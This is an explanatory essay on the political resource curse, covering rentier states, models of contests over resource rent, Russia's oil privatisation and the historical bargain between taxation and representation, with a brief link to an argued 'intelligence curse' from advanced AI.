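# The political resource curse and advanced AI: how concentrated wealth can free governments from their citizens

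## What the resource curse is, and which part of it concerns power

The resource curse is the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources, such as oil or diamonds, tend to have slower growth, worse government or more conflict than they otherwise would. This is surprising because finding oil gives a country more to spend. *The Natural Resource Curse*, a survey of the research by the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel (2012), opens with a contrast between two groups of countries. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong grew rich with very few natural resources to export, while Gabon, Venezuela and Zambia exported fuels and metals for four decades and grew slowly.

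The part of the resource curse that concerns power is the political resource curse, the claim that resource income makes government less democratic or less accountable. On this account, a ruler who can live on oil income does not need his subjects' taxes, and so has less reason to give them a say. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have extended this reasoning to AI, calling it the "intelligence curse". They argue that if AI did most paid work more cheaply than people, states and companies would lose their incentive to invest in people.

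The word "curse" covers several misfortunes that can occur separately. Citizens may be poor, as most people in the Congo are despite its diamonds. They may also be powerless without being poor. In the income rankings that Frankel cites, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates ranked just above Norway, but only the Norwegians could vote their government out. Or the state may run short of money. Nauru, a Pacific island that depended on phosphate mining, had the highest income per head of any country around 1970, but it had saved too little of the proceeds by the time the deposits ran out. The political resource curse is about powerlessness, so evidence about poverty or state finances bears on it only indirectly.

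### Rent, and the states that live on it

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something scarce, beyond what the owner needs to keep it in production. Suppose a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to produce, including wages, equipment and an ordinary return on investment, and sells for 70. The other 60 dollars are rent. If the price drops to 40 dollars, the rent halves to 30, but the owner keeps pumping because each barrel still sells for more than it costs to produce. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) quotes Adam Smith's general point that high or low wages and profits cause high or low prices, while high or low rent is the effect of those prices.

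Whoever controls the well can therefore take nearly all of the 60 dollars without stopping the flow of oil. If a government tried to take the same share of a carpenter's earnings, six dollars in every seven, the carpenter would soon move away, hide the money or stop working.

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its own people. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi defined the term more strictly, with four conditions. Rent must predominate in the economy, which he admitted is a matter of judgement, since every economy contains some. The rent must come from abroad. Only a few people must generate it, while the majority only distribute or use it. The government must be its main recipient.

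Beblawi regarded the requirement that rent come from abroad as crucial. A landlord class that lives on domestic rents needs productive tenants to pay them, so it depends on a working economy. A state that sells oil abroad, by contrast, can keep going with hardly any domestic production. The requirement that few people generate the rent excludes a country that lives on tourism, because tourism employs much of the population. The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all the conditions. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports, while no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the labour force worked in producing and distributing it.

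Not every resource lends itself to this. A point-source resource comes from a few sites that a small group can control, such as an oilfield or a deep diamond mine. Grain from a hundred thousand smallholdings is different, because a ruler who wants a share of it must deal with all of those farmers. However, Frankel cites research that counts plantation crops, and even coffee and cocoa, among the point-source resources that damage institutions.

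The government that results may be an autocracy, an oligarchy or both. Autocracy is rule by a person or group that citizens cannot remove by election. Oligarchy is rule by a small group that draws its power from its wealth and uses that power to protect its wealth. The two often coincide, as when a royal family owns the oil. But a general without a fortune can be an autocrat, and a few rich families can dominate a country that holds regular elections.

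### What lies in the ground and what a country lives on

Resource abundance is the amount of resources a country has in the ground, while resource dependence is the share of resources in its exports or revenue, or the size of its resource exports relative to its economy. A country can have a great deal of oil and depend on it very little. Much of the disagreement about the resource curse comes from studies that were meant to measure abundance but measured dependence instead.

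The political scientist Michael Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, illustrates the problem with measuring oil wealth by exports by comparing the United States and Nigeria. The United States produced more oil per person, but Nigeria exported more, because Americans were rich enough to use their own oil at home. In an invented example, two countries have equal populations and each produces oil worth 10 billion dollars a year. The rich one has an economy of 500 billion dollars and uses all its oil, so its oil exports are zero. The poor one has an economy of 20 billion dollars, uses 1 billion dollars' worth of oil and sells the rest abroad, so its oil exports equal 45 per cent of its economy. A researcher who compared export shares with living standards would find that oil is associated with poverty, even if oil had harmed neither country.

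Bad government can also be a cause of oil dependence rather than a result of it. Where war or corruption has driven out the factories, oil is what remains to export. Frankel notes that even recorded reserves, the usual measure of abundance, depend on more than geology, because they reflect discoveries, which depend on prices and explorers' skill. The United States, Canada, Australia and Chile developed their minerals well partly because their institutions and technology were good.

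Dependence still matters to the political argument, because the share of revenue that comes from oil might free a ruler from taxpayers, however much oil the country has. But a fair test of the argument needs a measure closer to abundance, because a ruler's own failures are less likely to have produced abundance than dependence. Figures on government revenue from extraction would help to connect the two, but Ross counts them among the hardest to obtain. The money arrives as royalties, taxes, fees and company profits, often at different offices, and governments can hide part of it by understating the value of the fuel they sell at home.

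### How the idea developed

Writers have distrusted easy riches for centuries. In the sixteenth century the French philosopher Jean Bodin held that fertile land made men soft and barren land made them industrious, and Adam Smith later warned lawmakers against encouraging the search for gold and silver mines. The modern argument about resource wealth developed separately among scholars of the Middle East, who studied the state, and economists, who studied growth.

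A rentier state is one that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Ross credits Hossein Mahdavy, who wrote about Iran in 1970, with giving the term this meaning. In 1987 Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a volume on the Arab states that developed the term into a theory of government. Luciani distinguished states that live off domestic production from states that allocate income from abroad. Beblawi argued that citizens who pay almost no taxes demand less political participation. He also described how oil income made citizenship a source of profit in the Gulf, where foreigners who wanted to practise a trade needed a local sponsor, who lent his name and took a share of the proceeds.

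The term "resource curse" came from the study of economic growth. In *Sustaining Development in Mineral Economies* (1993), the economic geographer Richard Auty examined six ore-exporting countries (Peru, Bolivia, Chile, Jamaica, Zambia and Papua New Guinea) and argued that mineral wealth can distort an economy until the benefit becomes a curse. Ross cites this book as the earliest published use of the term. In 1994, Auty called the pattern "not an iron law" but a strong recurrent tendency (quoted in Chatham House's *The Resource Curse Revisited*, 2015).

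Sachs and Warner (1995), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, reported that economies with high resource exports relative to national income in 1971 tended to grow slowly over the next eighteen years, even after allowing for initial income, trade policy, investment and the efficiency of government. In an extended version under the same title, Sachs and Warner (1997) estimated the size of the effect. The average country in their data had resource exports worth 16 per cent of its economy. In their simplest estimate, a country whose resource export share was 16 percentage points higher than another's grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly; their lowest estimate was about 0.6 points. Over twenty years, that difference would leave an economy somewhere between an eighth and a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been.

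Despite the title, Sachs and Warner measured resource dependence. They chose this measure because they could find usable reserve figures only for oil, gas and a few major minerals, and experts at the US Bureau of Mines told them that many reserve estimates were just a fixed multiple of production. They also tried mineral production and land area per person, and found the same negative association with growth.

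Two features of the study limit its use as evidence about power. Its resource exports include farm products, which are seldom point-source resources. It also leaves out eight oil exporters, including Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, because their data were incomplete. The best-known statistical work on the curse therefore omits the states that Beblawi had in mind. Sachs and Warner expected that including these slow-growing countries would have strengthened their result, which is plausible for growth. But growth rates don't measure whether citizens in those countries had a say in government.

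### Six channels, of which two concern institutions

By 2012 researchers had proposed so many explanations that Frankel sorted them into six channels, that is, routes by which resources might do harm:

1. **Long-run prices.** Commodity prices might fall over the decades relative to the prices of manufactured goods, so that exporters of raw materials grow steadily poorer.
2. **Volatility.** Commodity prices swing widely, and workers and capital lie idle while they shift from one industry to another and back.
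3. **Loss of manufacturing.** Resource extraction may permanently crowd out factories, which on some theories are where an economy learns the most.
4. **Autocratic or oligarchic institutions.** A ruler or elite that pays its way by physical control of the resource has little need for the rule of law, broad property rights or the consent of the governed.
5. **Anarchic institutions.** Nobody can enforce ownership, so people strip the resource too fast or fight a civil war over it.
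6. **Dutch disease.** A commodity boom, like the one that followed the Netherlands' gas discoveries of the late 1950s, pushes up the currency and government spending and draws labour away from other export industries, and the country suffers when the boom ends.

Frankel rejects the explanation based on long-run prices, because commodity prices show no clear downward trend, and accepts the other five as important. The total of six depends partly on how the explanations are grouped, since an earlier version of the survey counted seven, with war and overly rapid depletion as separate entries.

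Four of the six channels concern prices, currencies and the mix of industries. They could impoverish a perfectly democratic country, and they imply nothing about who rules it. Only the anarchic channel and the autocratic or oligarchic channel concern institutions, and they describe nearly opposite conditions. Under anarchy, no one holds the resource securely. Frankel's examples include the gold and silver rushes of the American West, where miners jumped one another's claims, and the long wars in Angola and Sudan. The political resource curse belongs to the autocratic or oligarchic channel, in which a person or group does hold the resource securely and does harm because it no longer needs some things from everyone else. A country can pass from one condition to the other when a faction wins, but the harm is different in kind.

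Drawing on a theory of Auty's, Frankel writes that in countries with high rents the resource sets off a "political contest to capture ownership". He adds that oil revenue may have freed Middle Eastern governments from the need to tax their peoples, and that this may have freed them from the need for democracy. He reports that many statistical studies find that countries dependent on oil or minerals tend to have authoritarian governments, while others reject the link.

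Frankel concludes that commodity wealth can be used for ill as easily as for good. Botswana and the Congo both have abundant diamonds, but when he wrote, Botswana had the best record in continental Africa for democracy, stability and growth, and the Congo had one of the worst. Many of the researchers he cites attribute the difference to timing. They think a country that already has good institutions when it finds the resource is more likely to spend the income on the nation than on an elite. If they are right, resource wealth has no single effect on government, and the useful question is at what point things go wrong in the countries it harms.

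The argument about power has several steps. It begins with a valuable resource at a few sites that a small group can hold. Factions compete to own it instead of creating new wealth. The winner collects the rent, needs less tax from citizens, and so has less reason to answer to them. The rent can also pay for police and soldiers, and citizens who still demand a say face more repression. Each step is a separate claim, and support for one does not establish the next. Norway, for example, has the concentrated resource, and its state collects much of the rent, but it had elections and parties before it had oil, and its voters can still dismiss the government.

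## The contest to own a concentrated resource

Summarising Richard Auty's rent-cycling theory, Frankel contrasts the "political contest to capture ownership" in high-rent countries with low-rent countries, where the government must motivate its people to create wealth. In a contest for ownership, factions struggle to control a resource, and effort that could have created wealth is wasted on capturing it. The contest also tends to leave someone in control. A country can suffer greatly from either the waste or the control that results, and little from the other.

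### Auty's rent-cycling theory

Auty (2010), in *Links between Resource Extraction, Governance and Development*, argues that the amount of rent determines how a ruling elite prefers to channel it into the economy. Rent can enter through markets, as when exporters keep their earnings and invest them, or through patronage, as when officials give jobs, contracts and licences to supporters. With little rent, the elite gets most of the money it can spend as it likes from taxes on a growing economy, so it gains from roads, schools and secure property that make other people productive. With a lot of rent, patronage rewards the elite sooner and more reliably, while the benefits of growth may arrive after the present rulers have gone. Because a ruler can collect rent without taking part in the work that produces it, Auty describes it as "up for grabs", so factions compete politically for its "capture".

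Frankel's word "ownership" is narrower than Auty's "capture". In *Aid and Rent-Driven Growth*, Auty (2007) counts foreign aid as rent, along with the income that governments create by regulation, for instance by issuing a few import licences whose holders can charge high prices. Factions can compete for the office that distributes aid, even though nobody owns aid the way a company owns an oilfield. Auty puts natural resource rent at a tenth to a fifth of GDP in a typical developing country, and total rent at a fifth to a third or more. Auty and Furlonge, in a later restatement, give a range of a tenth to two-fifths.

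Mauritania had a contest of this broader kind. For three decades it received rent worth about a third of its GDP, mostly as aid. The elite used public office to win over tribal leaders and divide the opposition, and governments changed through coups. Officials rotated quickly through their posts, which encouraged them to take what they could while in office. By some estimates they took a quarter of public revenue.

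In the rest of the theory, governments spend the rent on patronage, in the form of protected factories and public jobs that could not survive in a market. These grow faster than the rent, so the government takes more from the exporters who pay for them. The exporters become less competitive as the country comes to depend on them more, and when export prices fall, growth collapses. Those who live on the rent then resist reform, which prolongs the collapse. During the coffee boom of the late 1970s, Kenya's government left its coffee farmers with only a third of the world price. The country's income per head grew by 2.8 per cent a year in the 1960s and 1970s, but by only 0.3 per cent a year in the 1980s.

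Auty's figures for groups of countries fit this account of growth. In small oil exporters, rent was 21 per cent of GDP in 1994, and income per head fell by 0.7 per cent a year between 1985 and 1997. In large resource-poor countries, rent was about 11 per cent of GDP, and income per head rose by 4.7 per cent a year. However, the period includes the oil price collapse of 1986, which would have hurt oil exporters under any government. The figures also can't show whether anyone fought over the rent or who won it.

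Auty finds two countries south of the Sahara that escaped the resource curse. Botswana had a point-source resource, diamonds, and total rent of a fifth to a quarter of GDP, yet its government typically invested two-fifths of its revenue abroad. Mauritius had a sugar windfall worth an extra 7.4 per cent of GDP a year from 1972 to 1975. Its government took only 5 to 12 per cent of the windfall in tax and left most of the rest with the planters, who invested some of it in export factories. Auty attributes both successes partly to fear. Botswana's rulers thought the monopoly that held up diamond prices might fail, and Mauritius's rulers faced ethnic conflict and a shortage of land. If so, a ruler's expectations can outweigh the incentive that high rent creates, and the size of the rent alone does not predict the outcome.

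### How much a contest wastes

Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which money buys tickets. In the standard version, which Gordon Tullock set out in 1980, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and no contestant gets its money back. Let the prize be worth 100.

With two equal contestants, each spends 25. Each has an even chance of the prize of 100, worth 50 on average, which leaves 25 after its costs. If one side spent 26 instead, its chance would rise to 26 in 51, worth 50.98, but it would be left with 24.98. Spending 24 would leave it with the same amount. Neither side gains by changing its spending, so together they spend 50 to decide who gets 100. With five contestants, each spends 16 for a one-in-five chance and is left with an average of 4, so together they spend 80. In general, *n* equal contestants spend a fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* of the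 prize, which approaches the whole prize as more join.

In this model, doubling the prize doubles what the factions spend to win it, so a rise in the oil price intensifies the contest. If rent were 20 per cent of GDP, two equal factions would waste 10 per cent of GDP competing for it. The model overstates the waste when factions spend on bribes, because a bribe only passes money to an official, while hiring soldiers, lobbyists and organisers uses up their time.

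Rivals are seldom equally strong. Suppose one faction already controls the army, so that each unit it spends counts as much as four of its opponent's. Each side now spends 16, total waste falls from 50 to 32, and the stronger side wins four times out of five. Unequal contests therefore waste less than even ones, but they leave outsiders with little hope of displacing whoever rules.

### Groups that share a budget

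Often several groups stay inside one government and draw on the same treasury, and none of them wins outright. Tornell and Lane (1994), in *Are Windfalls a Curse?*, modelled this situation to explain why some countries spent more than the entire windfall, even though they knew it was temporary. The groups in their model are spending ministries, provincial governments, state-owned enterprises and strong private companies.

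Each group can leave money in the common pool of public assets or move it into a project of its own, where it earns less but rivals cannot reach it. Suppose there are two groups, the pool earns 10 per cent a year, and private projects earn 4 per cent. For either group, the return on a dollar left in the pool is 10 per cent minus the share of the pool that the other group takes each year. If the other group takes 6 per cent, the dollar earns 4 per cent in either place, so the group has no reason to change how much it takes. In this equilibrium both groups take 6 per cent. Together they take 12 per cent of a pool that earns 10 per cent, so the pool shrinks by 2 per cent a year.

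Now a price boom raises the pool's return from 10 to 12 per cent. Each group can take 8 per cent and still leave the other with a return of 4, so neither provokes the other into grabbing everything at once. Total taking rises by four points, from 12 to 16 per cent, which is twice the rise in the return, and the pool shrinks by 4 per cent a year instead of 2. Tornell and Lane call this more-than-proportional response the voracity effect. A ruler with sole control of the pool would have no rival to race against and could save the windfall.

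With *n* groups, a pool return of *a* and a private return of *b*, each group takes (*a* − *b*)/(*n* − 1). Each extra point of pool return therefore raises total taking by *n*/(*n* − 1) points, or 2 points with two groups and 1.25 with five. Lane and Tornell (1999) thus conclude in *The Voracity Effect* that spreading power more widely leads to faster growth and a milder reaction to booms.

In Tullock's contest, by contrast, additional rivals increase the waste because every newcomer bids for the same fixed prize. Groups sharing a budget stop taking once the pool earns them no more than their own projects would, and when there are many groups, each needs to take only a little to bring the return down to that level. Whether more factions make matters worse therefore depends on whether they are fighting to own the resource or dividing its income. Lane and Tornell (1996), in *Power, Growth,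 and the Voracity Effect*, add that voracity requires weak institutions and groups that are sufficiently willing to shift consumption between the present and the future.

During the coffee boom that followed a severe frost in 1975, Cameroon had a windfall worth 9 per cent of GDP. One authority controlled its spending, and its balance with the rest of the world improved by 0.4 per cent of GDP. Costa Rica and Ivory Coast, where several groups had claims on the budget, had windfalls of 11 and 20 per cent, and their balances worsened by 1.7 and 5.7 per cent. During Nigeria's oil boom, competition among state governments led to two large steel mills, at Ajaokuta and Aladja, each estimated to cost 1 billion dollars. They ended up costing 4 billion and 2 billion, and neither ran at more than a quarter of capacity. State governments had reason to compete for such mills even at a loss to the country,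 because politicians from other states could not take money already spent on them.

Tornell and Lane studied seven countries and report that formal features such as federalism or dictatorship did not predict the outcome. They relied on other scholars' judgements of who controlled each budget, which could make their argument circular, since a scholar might conclude that control was divided after seeing a government overspend. The countries that saved their windfalls were Cameroon, Indonesia under Suharto and Chile under Pinochet, all ruled by autocrats. Concentrated control may have protected public money in these countries, but their citizens could not vote out the rulers who held that control.

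### Producing or grabbing

A third model concerns people with a talent for business, who might use it to build a firm or to obtain a share of the rent. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argue in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* that their choice depends on institutions. Where institutions are "grabber friendly", people who specialise in capturing rent get most of it. Where institutions are "producer friendly", producers receive their share too, and grabbing brings no special advantage.

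In an invented economy of 100 such people, each earns 10 if all of them produce. Producers buy from one another, so for every ten who leave production, each remaining producer earns 0.5 less. Under fully grabber-friendly institutions, the grabbers divide all the rent equally among themselves, and people move from production to grabbing until grabbers and producers earn the same. Under fully producer-friendly institutions, everyone receives an equal share of the rent, so everyone keeps producing.

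| Resource rent | Producers | Grabbers | Income of each person | National income, grabber friendly | National income, producer friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 180 | 80 | 20 | 9 | 900 | 1,180 |
| 320 | 60 | 40 | 8 | 800 | 1,320 |

With grabber-friendly institutions, a rent of 320 leaves the country 200 poorer than it would have been without the resource. The loss comes partly from producers who became grabbers and partly from the remaining producers, who lost customers. Without the loss of customers, grabbing would only cancel out the gain from the resource.

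Most countries lie between the two extremes, and in these the size of the resource matters. With a rent of 320 and everyone producing, each person receives 10 from production and 3.2 in rent. Anyone who switched to grabbing would lose the 10, so they would gain by switching only if a grabber got more than about four times a producer's share of the rent. With a rent of 180, a grabber would need more than six times a producer's share. Institutions that limit a grabber to five times a producer's share would therefore keep everyone producing when the rent is 180, but not when it is 320.

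Mehlum and colleagues tested the theory by building on the work of Sachs and Warner, who had found no role for institutions. They confirmed their hypothesis that resources reduce income where institutions are poor and raise it where institutions are good. The finding concerns income, and the model would count an autocrat as producer friendly if he enforced contracts and shared out oil money by a fixed formula, even if nobody could remove him.

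### Oligarchy, autocracy or civil war

Because fighting destroys part of the prize, factions should prefer a deal. Suppose a war would destroy 30 of a prize worth 100 and each of two sides has an even chance of winning. Each expects 35 from war, so both would gain from an even split of 50 each. But the split is hard to sustain, because whoever holds the oilfield this year can spend the income on soldiers and refuse to share it next year. The political scientist James Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and many of the factors that decide the outcome of a contest affect whether the factions can solve it.

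Civil war is most likely where no faction is strong enough to dominate the others, no court or custom makes promises binding, and rebels can extract the resource themselves. Frankel notes that factions are more likely to fight over oil or diamonds they can simply take than over a resource that needs much labour and capital. Men with shovels can live off diamonds in a riverbed, but an offshore oilfield needs engineers, equipment and buyers who trust the seller's title, and these requirements favour whoever holds the capital city.

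Several studies have found that countries dependent on oil and minerals have more civil wars. But Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argued in 2009 that war makes countries more dependent on extraction, not the other way around. When they corrected for this, dependence no longer predicted conflict.

The contest tends to end in autocracy where one faction controls the army and the income passes through a single treasury. A rival must then seize the treasury to get the income, and its best chance is a coup, as in Mauritania. Oligarchy is more likely where several groups own separate mines, estates or companies and each can protect its property through courts, hired guards or friends in government. Such an oligarchy can hold elections as long as the results do not threaten its property.

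In Auty's scheme, high rent worsens whichever form of government a country has. An autocracy becomes predatory, an oligarchy stays concentrated, and a democracy splits into camps that use office to reward their own clients. When rent is low, early industrialisation creates many competing interest groups, which prevent any single faction from capturing policy. Auty also cites Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, who found that among high-rent countries, democracies grew more slowly than autocracies. Their explanation is that a party with plenty of rent can buy swing votes with favours, whereas a new road or school also benefits its opponents' supporters.

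The longest record of oligarchy built on concentrated resources comes from the Americas. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff asked why industry developed first in the north of the hemisphere, even though Europeans had once valued the south more. In 1667 the Dutch gave up their claim to New York in exchange for Suriname, and a century later France was willing to give up Canada to keep its sugar plantations on Guadeloupe. As Frankel summarises their argument, mines and plantations led to slavery, inequality and dictatorship, while land suited to fishing and small farms led to more equal and democratic societies. The difference persisted through rules about who could vote, attend school, own land or immigrate. When the industrial revolution came, societies built on forced labour were poorly placed to industrialise.

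The Arab oil states needed very few workers to produce oil, but these elites needed hundreds to run a sugar plantation. The planters still gave their workers no say because they could force them to work, and being needed gives people power only if they can refuse.

The same crop could lead to different outcomes. Small farmers grew much of Costa Rica's coffee, while Guatemala's came largely from estates that used forced labour. The outcome depended partly on who controlled the land and the army when the coffee trade began.

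### Who holds the title: Russia and its neighbours

Governments that took over their oil industries in the 1970s made ownership a matter of state policy, and the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 again raised the question of who should own oil. In *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal compared five successor states that had petroleum and a common Soviet past but chose different forms of ownership. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept ownership and control with the state. Azerbaijan kept state ownership but brought in foreign companies. Kazakhstan let foreign companies own much of the industry, and Russia sold most of its oil companies to its own citizens.

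Jones Luong and Weinthal conclude that the form of ownership determines whether oil is a curse, and that private domestic ownership works best. Where the state owns and runs the oil industry, the same officials earn and spend the money, and none of them gains from clear rules. Private domestic owners want to limit what the state can take, and the state wants taxes it can count on, so both have a reason to bargain for a written tax code. The main strength of the comparison is that it holds the Soviet inheritance roughly constant, but Russia is its only example of private domestic ownership.

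Russia's owners acquired their companies in a contest of the kind Auty describes. In 1995 the government was short of money and faced a presidential election the following year. In a scheme known as loans-for-shares, it borrowed from a handful of banks and pledged its shares in oil and metal companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and in most cases the lenders acquired the shares in auctions that they or their associates had organised. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, obtained 78 per cent of the oil company Yukos for about 310 million dollars. By 2003 Yukos had a market value of more than 30 billion dollars. Higher oil prices and better management account for part of that increase, but an open auction would probably still have raised far more than Menatep paid.

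The first round created an oligarchy. The buyers helped pay for Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996, and had a strong reason to, since his Communist opponent might have cancelled the sales. They had put their effort into gaining access to officials, which helps people win a contest for ownership.

The second round began in 2003, when oil prices were much higher than in 1995 and the oil companies were therefore worth more. In October the authorities arrested Khodorkovsky, who had been financing opposition parties. Tax officials then claimed more than 20 billion dollars from Yukos. In December 2004 the state auctioned the company's main production unit to an unknown firm, and within days the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm. The following year the state gas company Gazprom paid 13 billion dollars for Sibneft, which had also been privatized through loans-for-shares and whose owners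 had stayed on good terms with the government. Some oligarchs kept their fortunes, but they now held them at the president's discretion.

The change was from oligarchy towards autocracy. It happened without a civil war because by 2003 one side controlled the police, the courts and the tax service, which made the contest lopsided in Tullock's terms. Jones Luong and Weinthal could reply that private owners did bring about a better tax code while they lasted. But their argument depends on these owners, who could not protect themselves even though they were among the richest people in the country. The owners had profited from the lack of impartial courts before their wealth gave them a reason to want such courts.

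### The objection that weak institutions came first

Russia's courts were weak before anyone pledged a share of Yukos. Belarus and Tajikistan also inherited Soviet institutions and became autocracies, though they have little oil or gas. One could therefore argue that weak institutions cause both the scramble for resources and the bad government that follows, and that the contest is only a symptom. Mehlum and colleagues' main model is consistent with this objection, because it takes institutions as given and describes how people act within them. *The ‘Resource Curse’*, a survey published by the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, goes further and finds significant shortcomings in the theory and evidence behind both the rent-seeking and the rentier-state versions of the curse.

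Auty's African cases are open to the same challenge. He says high rent does the most damage where there is ethnic tension, heavy state intervention and a young democracy. Most African countries had all of these at independence, and any of them might have slowed growth even without high rent. He also argues that resource-poor countries such as those of the Sahel can suffer the curse through aid and regulation. That makes the theory harder to refute, since almost every poor government has aid to distribute or licences to sell.

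The objection is strong against the claim that a resource alone makes a well-governed country badly governed, but weaker against the claim that it keeps a badly governed country from improving. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) presents a formal model in which leaders who face few limits before they come to rely on resource income have little incentive to create them afterwards. Weak institutions come first, but the resource removes a reason to repair them. *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik 2006) describes a worse possibility, a "double resource curse", in which a country with bad institutions loses income because people turn to grabbing resource income, and its institutions then deteriorate further.

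The order of events can help distinguish these accounts, but only where there is a record of how a country was governed before its resource became valuable. Botswana inherited a parliamentary system and a tradition of consensual politics in 1966, and came to depend on diamonds only later. Its history fits Wiens's model, although Auty cautions that its diamond income was unusually stable and that its institutions have never had to withstand a sudden surge of money. If Wiens is right, the best time to limit a ruler's power is before the income arrives, while he still has something to gain by agreeing.

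## Why taxing citizens might make rulers answer to them

What a ruler usually stands to gain by accepting limits on his power is money. The tax bargain is the exchange in which rulers who need taxes give taxpayers a say in government. The political resource curse depends on it, because oil can only free a ruler from his taxpayers if they had some hold over him before. The argument has five premises:

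1. Rulers need revenue.
2. Citizens can withhold some of it, and will use this power to make demands.
3. Rulers gain more by bargaining with citizens than by forcing them to pay.
4. In return, citizens receive representation, meaning a body such as a parliament that can refuse what the ruler asks.
5. A ruler with enough income from elsewhere does not need to bargain.

### Two rulers with the same budget

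Suppose two rulers each have a budget of 100. One gets 90 from taxes and 10 from oil, and the other gets 10 from taxes and 90 from oil. In both countries the citizens demand a parliament and withhold half their taxes until they get one. The tax-funded ruler loses 45 and the oil-funded ruler loses 5.

Suppose also that a parliament would cost either ruler 20, because it would make him spend money on things he does not want. The tax-funded ruler is 25 better off if he grants one. The oil-funded ruler would pay 20 to recover 5, so he lets his citizens keep their money. With these numbers, a parliament is worth granting only if taxes supply more than 40 of the 100.

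Taxes give citizens influence over a government only to the extent that citizens could withhold the money. A government's fiscal dependence is the share of its revenue that its citizens could withhold by working less, hiding income or refusing to pay. If taxes make up 90 per cent of revenue in one country and 10 per cent in another, and citizens in each could withhold at most half their taxes, fiscal dependence is 45 per cent in the first and 5 per cent in the second. A state funded entirely by taxes could have almost no fiscal dependence if nobody could avoid paying them.

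The tax-funded ruler could also send soldiers to collect the missing 45. If they cost 15 and recovered 30, he would gain 15, less than the 25 he gains from granting a parliament. If they cost 10 and recovered 40, he would gain 30 and have no reason to bargain. With the same budget, he might therefore grant a parliament or crush the tax strike, depending on how well force works.

The example treats the citizens as a single actor. But one person who refuses to pay taxes makes no difference to a large state and may go to prison, so refusing works only if many people do it together.

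### What each side gains by agreeing

The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw the great change in European history as the shift from rulers who lived off their own estates to states that lived off taxes on private income. By that standard, a government funded by its own oilfields resembles a medieval king, because its income comes from property it owns rather than from taxing its citizens.

Moore (2004), in *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, describes how the need for taxes could have led to representation. European states were constantly at war or threatened by it, and those that could not raise enough money risked conquest. Taxing by force raised little, because people resisted and collectors who used intimidation could keep much of the money. If rulers and the main taxpayers agreed on taxes and spending, collection became cheaper and both sides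 could plan ahead. Taxpayers who had helped decide on a war were more willing to pay for it. Their representatives also had a reason to check the accounts for waste and theft.

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that to make people more willing to pay taxes, governments may defer to their wishes, and that citizens whose assets are easier to move get a better bargain. A London cloth merchant, unlike a landowner, could move his business to Amsterdam or Antwerp if the king treated him badly.

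In the example above, suppose merchants and landowners each pay 45 of the 90 in taxes. The merchants can move two thirds of their business abroad, which would cost the ruler 30. The landowners can hide a ninth of their crop, which would cost him 5. The ruler would gain from adopting a policy that costs him 20 if it kept the merchants' business from leaving, but not if it only stopped the landowners from hiding their crop. Only the merchants can therefore influence this policy, even though both groups pay the same amount. Bates and Lien present their model as an account of democracy's limitations as well as its origins, since it explains how particular parts of the private sector gain control over policy.

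### England after 1688

England is the standard case. In the seventeenth century, its kings and Parliament fought over who could authorise taxes, and the dispute contributed to a civil war in the 1640s. In 1688, leading politicians helped replace James II with the Dutch prince William of Orange, and the settlement that followed confirmed that the crown could not tax without Parliament's consent.

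Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this arrangement benefited both sides. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend to them and then failed to repay on time. Once Parliament controlled taxation, lenders could expect it to vote the money to repay them. The government's debt rose from about 1 million pounds in 1688 to nearly 17 million in 1697, during a war with France. William gave up authority over public money, and in return he could borrow enough to fight a war that his predecessors could not have afforded.

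Moore doubts that this history generalises easily. Taxpayers who vote money for a ruler's forces must worry that he will use those forces to take more from them. English taxpayers had less to fear because they were paying mainly for a navy, and warships are of little use against inland villages. Merchants also wanted a navy to protect their trade. Parliament existed long before it gained authority over taxes, and it already brought large taxpayers and overseas traders together. Without it, the crown might have made separate deals with a few groups of merchants and left the others with nothing. In the eighteenth century, many of the state's lenders were also large taxpayers or members of Parliament, so they had several reasons to watch how the government spent its money.

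The settlement also left most taxpayers without a say in Parliament. It made the king answer to Parliament, but only a minority of men could vote, and much of the revenue came from duties on ordinary goods such as beer and salt, which everyone paid. England remained closer to an oligarchy than to a democracy for well over a century.

The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis disputes the claim that parliaments arose because weak rulers had to bargain with strong subjects. She finds that representative institutions failed where central power was originally weak and social groups had strong bargaining positions. On her account, a king first needed enough power to compel the great landowners to attend parliament and pay taxes. If she is right, rulers' need for money does not explain why parliaments arose, but it could still explain why an existing parliament gained control of the budget, as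 happened in England in 1688.

### Taxes taken by force

The sociologist Charles Tilly compared the rulers of early modern Europe to racketeers who charge for protection against dangers they partly create. In his account, rulers first used force to collect taxes for war, and bargained only when people resisted, conceding protection and limits on their own power. We should therefore still expect concessions, on his account, but only where resistance is hard to put down.

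Many rulers taxed heavily without making such concessions. In the 1720s Peter the Great imposed a poll tax on Russia's male peasants and townsmen to pay for his army, and the regiments he quartered in the countryside helped to collect it. Prussia's rulers used taxes to build one of the best armies in Europe while the assemblies of their nobles and towns lost power. According to Moore, coercion attracted rulers of farming countries because land cannot move, and peasants who would not pay could usually only revolt or flee to a frontier. The ruler could let landlords or private tax collectors force payment from the peasants, provided that these middlemen did not keep too much of it.

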